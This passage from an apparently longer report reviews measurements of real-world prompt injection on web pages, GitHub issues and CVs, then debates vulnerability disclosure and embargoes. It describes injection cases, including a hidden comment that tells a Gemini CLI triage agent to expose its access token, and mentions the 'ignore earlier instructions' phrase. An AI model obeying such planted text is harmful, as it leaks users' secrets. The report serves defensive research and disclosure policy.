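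Two later campaigns look more like organised crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler found one site posing as software documentation to run a payment scam and another impersonating a cryptocurrency service. The attackers had pushed both sites up the search results so that agents were more likely to find them. Greshake and colleagues had described this delivery method in 2023, though criminals had manipulated search results long before that.

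### Hidden text on GitHub

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub for hidden text, because a search for known phrases would miss new ones. They examined 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments, mostly from the year up to September 2026, and picked out text that GitHub does not display but an agent receives. Two language models sorted this text. The researchers then removed anything that came from a project's standard forms and checked the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

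Researchers confirmed 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI systems, or 16 per million items. Only 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, about one per 3.3 million items. Language models had labelled 1,019 of the items as attacks, but a manual check rejected most of those labels. Two thirds of the confirmed texts were notes that projects used to coordinate their own agents. The overall rate of hidden texts more than doubled between June and September 2026, but these notes had grown fivefold, so the increase is weak evidence of more attacks.

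Nakibly and Babo compare their rate with about 13 injections per million pages on the open web. That figure comes from dividing all 15,387 web injections by the 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, but more than 3,300 of those injections came from Censys and Shodan. Counting only the injections found through Common Crawl gives about ten per million.

The attacks on GitHub were rare but much more targeted than those on web pages. More than half addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up in the project's files. Nineteen tried to steal secrets. In July 2026, for example, somebody opened an apparently ordinary bug report on Google's Gemini CLI, a programming assistant. A hidden comment told the agent that looks for duplicate reports to copy its access token to a place where a later step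 might reveal it. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded once the researchers removed the hidden comments.

This method ignores injections that people can see, so it would not have counted the break-in at Cline, which began with the visible title of an issue. Some of the 43 may also be the work of security researchers, because Nakibly and Babo excluded tests only if they were harmless and clearly labeled as tests.

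### Email and private documents

Web archives do not contain email, calendars or uploaded files. The main evidence about private documents comes from job applications. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, studied 196,682 CVs held by the recruitment company hireEZ. One of their detectors searched for text too small or too pale to read and used a language model to judge whether it was hidden on purpose. The other compared an image of each page with the text software extracted from it.

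About 1% of the CVs contained hidden material meant to influence the screening. More than 90% of these hid only data, such as a list of skills, without any instruction. Some of those applicants may have been trying to fool older software that counts keywords. This report's definition of prompt injection requires an instruction, which brings the share below 0.1%. That could still be up to a hundred times the rate for pages in Common Crawl. Applicants have an obvious motive and know that software may read their CVs. The share of CVs with hidden material rose sharply at times in 2024, so people were trying this on real employers well before the National Cyber Security Centre used a doctored CV as its example in December 2025.

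No comparable count exists for email, although a thief who wants a particular person's data would naturally start there. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes a laboratory test in which hidden text in an email took over an unprotected summariser every time. The test shows that the method can work, but it doesn't measure how many such emails people receive.

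### What the counts say about publication

Google's search for copies of published attacks comes closest to showing directly what attackers do with researchers' prompts. If publishing a prompt led to many attacks, as disclosing ordinary software flaws often did, some copies should have appeared on public pages. Google saw few, which is some evidence for Miessler's view that attackers do not depend on published examples.

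But they were more likely to appear elsewhere than on the open web. Several of the best-known attacks of 2025, including EchoLeak and the theft of local files through Comet, arrived by email or calendar invitation. Someone who copied those attacks would send the text to a victim and have no reason to put it on a public page. A hostile website can also show the injection only to visitors that look like AI agents and send Common Crawl a harmless page.

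The researchers found simple wording partly because they searched for it, so its popularity doesn't show that attackers lack better ideas. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their injections tell the model to abandon its task, but many of the 3,963 phrases they searched for do that. They call their total a lower bound because they could miss disguised, non-English and entirely new wording. Ye and colleagues' work suggests that injections that read like ordinary requests from the user are more effective, and these might contain none of the listed phrases.

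The line about ignoring earlier instructions has been famous since Goodside's tweets of September 2022, and it now makes up much of what people hide on their web pages. This looks like the copying by unskilled people that Cox fears, but it is less clear that publication caused much harm, because most of the copies are pranks or attempts to keep bots away. The phrase is also obvious enough that Preamble had found a version of it months before Goodside.

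The attacks on GitHub suggest more copying than Google saw. Nakibly and Babo cite earlier demonstrations in which researchers stole credentials from Gemini CLI and other coding agents through GitHub comments and titles. The 2026 attackers used the same general method, sometimes against the same product. The study does not show whether they learned it from the demonstrations or worked it out by reading the projects' public settings.

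All of these searches count texts that somebody placed, which is a poor guide to harm. The random-number line appeared thousands of times and probably did little more harm than producing bad summaries, while the break-in at Cline took a single text. The counts also don't show whether any agent read the text, had the permissions the attacker needed, or obeyed.

Bargury's comparison with malware fits injections already in use. Nakibly and Babo released all their findings, and Unit 42 listed the sites it found and shared its results with other security companies. A filter for the 54 most common templates would catch 95% of the web injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected, but a serious attacker could evade it by changing the wording.

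The archives could support a better test of whether publication causes copying. A researcher could choose a published prompt with distinctive wording and search for it in each monthly edition of Common Crawl from before and after the prompt was published, much as Bilge and Dumitras traced malicious files. None of these studies did so. The search would still miss attackers who put the published idea in their own words.

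## Disclosure practice in ordinary software comes under strain, 2025 to 2026

By 2026, some of the most widely used software no longer fit the picture people usually have in mind when they compare prompt injection with ordinary software flaws, in which one researcher finds a flaw and one vendor fixes it. The Linux kernel, for example, runs on many servers and every Android phone. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reports that the kernel's private security list went from two or three reports a week in 2024 to five to ten a day by March 2026. Most of the reports were sound, but many described the same flaws, because different people had run the same AI tools on the same code.

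### Why AI tools raise the rediscovery rate

Anyone can give a language model part of an open-source program and ask it to look for mistakes. The leading models are available to everyone, and people ask them similar questions, so they often get similar answers. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, has found flaws this way. On 6 May 2026, he wrote that results depend a lot on how the user handles the tool and even more on luck. But people can make up for bad luck by trying again. A week earlier, Tarreau (2026) had argued that a determined person could run a small model several times, and that bigger models just find flaws faster.

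More searching raises the rediscovery rate even if nobody gets better at it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one attacker would take 1,000 days on average to find a particular flaw. If 100 attackers search independently, the first finds it after ten days on average. In the loss formula, *r* then rises from 0.001 to 0.1 per day. With the other numbers unchanged from the ordinary software example, the embargo that causes as much loss as immediate publication shrinks from 148 days to about 19.

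Maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, have seen signs of such a change. Tarreau mentions up to three reports of the same issue within two days. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at the Linux company Red Hat, says that independent groups using language models report the same flaw while it is still under embargo (Lang, 2026). Neither gives the share of duplicate reports. Their accounts, like the rediscovery studies of 2005 and 2017, also miss attackers who find a flaw and don't report it.

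### The proposal to give up embargoes

On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, wrote to oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, said he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily discover any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, which would make an embargo pointless. He also worried that a maintainer who asks a chatbot to help fix a secret flaw might reveal it to a later user, because companies may train new models on what people type into the old ones.

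The worry about leaks was not well supported. Greg Dahlman (2026) replied that flaws shared on the private lists for Linux distributors can be kept secret for at most 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a large model. Colleagues told Stanley that new data takes about six months to reach the public models, which is longer than the 90-day maximum embargo in his own projects. He was not sure that the delay would stay that long.

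The argument from parallel discovery is stronger. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) pointed out that a single attacker with a similar model could find the same flaw, and that maintainers cannot know who else has run the same tool and not told them. He would refuse embargoes for all such flaws. Dahlman thought this rule too crude, because an attacker is much less likely to repeat a search that might have cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars than one that somebody ran with a small model on a home computer. Tarreau's point about running a small model repeatedly partly answers this, but nobody in the discussion had tested how many of the flaws found by expensive searches a cheap model can also find.

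Dahlman also argued that giving up embargoes does not get anything fixed. Models have made flaws easier to find without making secure code equally easy to write, and every urgent public report interrupts maintainers who are already behind. Stanley replied the next day that private handling had become part of the delay. He described a process "bursting at the seams", in which overworked coordinators broke embargoes by accident and developers used public chatbots to write fixes for secret flaws anyway. If he made reports public on arrival, many more people could help.

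The loss formula suggests that this practical argument matters at least as much as rediscovery. With *r* at 0.1, a 15-day embargo still leads to less loss than publication if the fix takes 15 days either way. Publication leads to less loss only if secrecy delays the fix beyond about 19 days. Fast rediscovery is therefore a good reason to keep embargoes short, but dropping them makes sense only if public handling is also faster.

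ROI AI (2026), which had reported a dozen flaws to OpenStack, called publication absurd because it put maintainers under time pressure and helped attackers. It later added that Stanley had not called any of its reports duplicates, and that it would not have reported one serious flaw had it known that OpenStack would make it public. A dozen reports to one project cannot refute what kernel developers saw, but the threat to stop reporting deserves attention, because a project that publishes everything may lose reports of flaws that are hard to find. It needs those reports most, since somebody else will report the flaws that are easy to find.

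Stanley settled for reminding his colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes, but others went further. In May, Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle listed the kernel and three widely used DNS servers (programs that translate website names into numerical addresses) as projects whose maintainers seemed to agree with him.

### The kernel's rule

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed on 6 May that any security bug people find with AI should be public. He argued that a bug an ordinary AI tool can find is by definition not secret. Tarreau thought this "only 99.9% true" and wanted an exception for people who had done something others were unlikely to repeat, though he admitted that most reporters wrongly believed they had.

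The rule the kernel developers adopted that month has no such exception. According to the Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, anyone who used AI to find a bug must treat it as public, because several researchers keep finding the same bugs at about the same time, often on the same day. But reporters must not publish the reproducer (the program or instructions that trigger the bug). They mention that they have one, and maintainers can ask for it privately.

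Red teams make a similar distinction when they describe a technique but withhold the prompt. But the kernel's guidelines mention that AI tools can often generate a reproducer, so an attacker with a good model may need only a public description.

Tarreau also tries to give attackers less to work with by releasing the fix quickly but removing unneeded details from the note that accompanies it. In an exchange quoted by Ruano Rincón (2026), Yves-Alexis Perez objected that this also hides security fixes from the people who pass the software on to users. They may not realise that an update is urgent. An attacker with a language model can presumably check every small change for a hidden security fix, but a volunteer who packages hundreds of programs may not have time to.

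### React2Shell

Dropping the embargo would be dangerous for a flaw that attackers can exploit within hours of hearing about it. On 29 November 2025, Lachlan Davidson told Meta about such a flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. The flaw, which he called React2Shell, let a stranger run programs on a server without logging in, and it received the highest possible severity score. Meta's React team and the web company Vercel announced it and released a patch on 3 December.

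Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports attempts to exploit the flaw within hours of its announcement. Attackers had no reliable public code to copy at that point. Datadog Security Labs found that the first published proof of concept, which appeared a few hours after the announcement, did not work. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, puts the first real one about 30 hours after the announcement, and he published his own several hours later. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, from the security company Rapid7 (2025), reports that the company had confirmed a working public exploit by the afternoon of 4 December, US Eastern time, and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as one that attackers were exploiting at ten the next morning.

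Companies suffered break-ins. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency team, JPCERT/CC, describes a victim that several attackers hit within a short time, with results that included a defaced website. Amazon, quoted by The Record, saw attackers use automated scanners and individual proofs of concept, and linked some attempts to groups connected with the Chinese state.

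In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee of Rapid7 writes that attackers used a public proof of concept and that more than 50 organisations were targeted within hours. He gives no source for the number. He still favours publication, arguing that capable attackers write their own exploits and that defenders can use an AI model to turn a published one into detection rules within seconds. Rapid7 maintains Metasploit, which had a module for React2Shell by 5 December, so he is also defending his employer's practice.

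The timing supports McKee's claim about capable attackers, since the attempts began before working code was public. It does not show how many of the later attacks depended on that code. The case is evidence against Stanley's proposal on embargoes. Secrecy lasted four days, and customers had a patch to install when it ended. If Davidson had published on 29 November, attackers might have started within hours, with no patch available. The earlier figure of 19 days holds only if publication brings no extra attacks. If publication doubles the daily loss, an embargo would have to last about a month to do as much harm as publication.

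### Early notice without details

Project Zero has tried an intermediate course in a trial that Willis (2025) announced in July 2025. The team keeps its 90-day deadline, but within about a week of reporting a flaw it publishes who received the report, which product is concerned, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. It withholds technical details and any proof of concept until the deadline. Big Sleep, Google's AI project for finding flaws, follows the same practice.

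Project Zero wants fixes to reach users sooner. A chip company may fix a driver months before phone makers include the fix in their updates, and an early notice prompts them to ask about it. Willis calls the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". He accepts that it brings some vendors only unwelcome attention, because nobody else can act on it.

The policy would cover a prompt injection that one of these Google teams found and reported as a vulnerability, and other finders could follow it voluntarily. Zenity, for example, could have announced by the end of October 2025 that it had sent Perplexity a report about Comet, four months before it described the theft of local files. The announcement would hardly have helped attackers, who can assume that any AI browser has such weaknesses. It would not have helped users much either, because it would not have told them that local files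 were at risk. A notice that named the permission involved would be more useful. A company that builds its agent on another company's model is in the same position as the phone maker, and has the most to gain from hearing early that the model's maker is working on a fix.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in the software and hardware they sell in the EU, but only those that attackers are actively exploiting. Manufacturers must send a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploited vulnerability, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users,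 but need not tell the public.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This is broad enough to include prompt injection flaws, even those that can't be patched. The product must also fall under the Act. An installed browser like Comet probably does, along with the remote computing it needs to work, but a chatbot used only through a website probably does not.

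The requirement of active exploitation excludes most of the known cases. There must be reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw on somebody's system without permission, so the demonstrations by Brave and Zenity on their own accounts would not count. The attack on Cline came seven months too early to be covered. Even now, it might count as a severe incident, which manufacturers must also report, rather than as a flaw in the product, because the thief broke into Cline's publishing process. Companies can report only the attacks they notice, and Article 14 leaves open whether every new wording that gets past a model is a new vulnerability.

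### How far software has come to resemble prompt injection

| | Ordinary software in 2026 | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | Sometimes within days, when many people run AI tools on the same code | Probably fast for attack strings, varies for attack chains |
| From announcement to attack | Attempts within hours for React2Shell | Possibly no delay, since an attacker only has to write a persuasive text |
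| Repair | A change to the code can remove the flaw | Also true of an attack chain, but training only makes a string less reliable |
| Testing the repair | Run the reproducer again | A failed attempt is weak evidence about other wordings |
| Who can help with the repair | Anyone, if the code is open | Usually only the company, if the model is closed |

The kernel's guidelines state that a bug nobody can reproduce is not exploitable and so is not a security bug. By that standard, an injection that works in half of its trials would be hard to classify, and one that works in one trial out of 500 would probably not count as a security bug, even if many agents read the page containing it. Stanley's best reason for publishing also applies poorly to prompt injection, because volunteers who can write a patch for OpenStack cannot retrain ChatGPT.

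Bugtraq returned in August 2026 after five years of silence. Jonathan Brossard, who had bought the name, announced the relaunch at DEF CON. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* quoted him describing its mission as "full disclosure, researcher-first, no corporate filter". When the list began in 1993, its members published flaws because vendors did too little with private reports, but some maintainers now want public reports because they receive too many private ones.

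Jeff Moss, the founder of DEF CON, welcomed the return of the Bugtraq list and asked its readers to work out how to choose between full and coordinated disclosure. SecurityFocus' *Bugtraq Is Back* quotes his own starting point, that "the bug belongs to the finder". That principle is harder to apply when three people report the same bug within two days, because any one of them can end the embargo for the other two by posting the bug to Bugtraq.
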